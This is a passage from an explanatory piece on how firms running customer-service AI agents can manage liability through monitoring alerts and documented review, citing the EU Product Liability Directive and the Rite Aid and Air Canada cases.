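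Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured customer doesn't have to prove fault, but could use the alert to show that the product was defective. The new rules give claimants access to evidence and allow courts to presume a defect in some cases, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains. One such case is when a firm fails to disclose relevant evidence, so withholding the alert could be worse for the firm than producing it.

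Having fewer alerts does not necessarily make a firm safer, though it may be tempting for an agent outside the AI Act, where no general rule requires monitoring. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for not monitoring, and the tribunal faulted Air Canada for not taking care over accuracy. Without monitoring, a fault in the agent would also last longer and affect more customers.

Most alerts are false, and closing one isn't negligent if someone checked it properly. The retailer should record who closed each alert, when, and on what evidence, because a note like "probably noise" would be hard to defend in court. "Read 50 conversations in Arabic, two wrong decisions" is a good reason to close the December alert, since a 20% error rate would have produced about ten wrong decisions.
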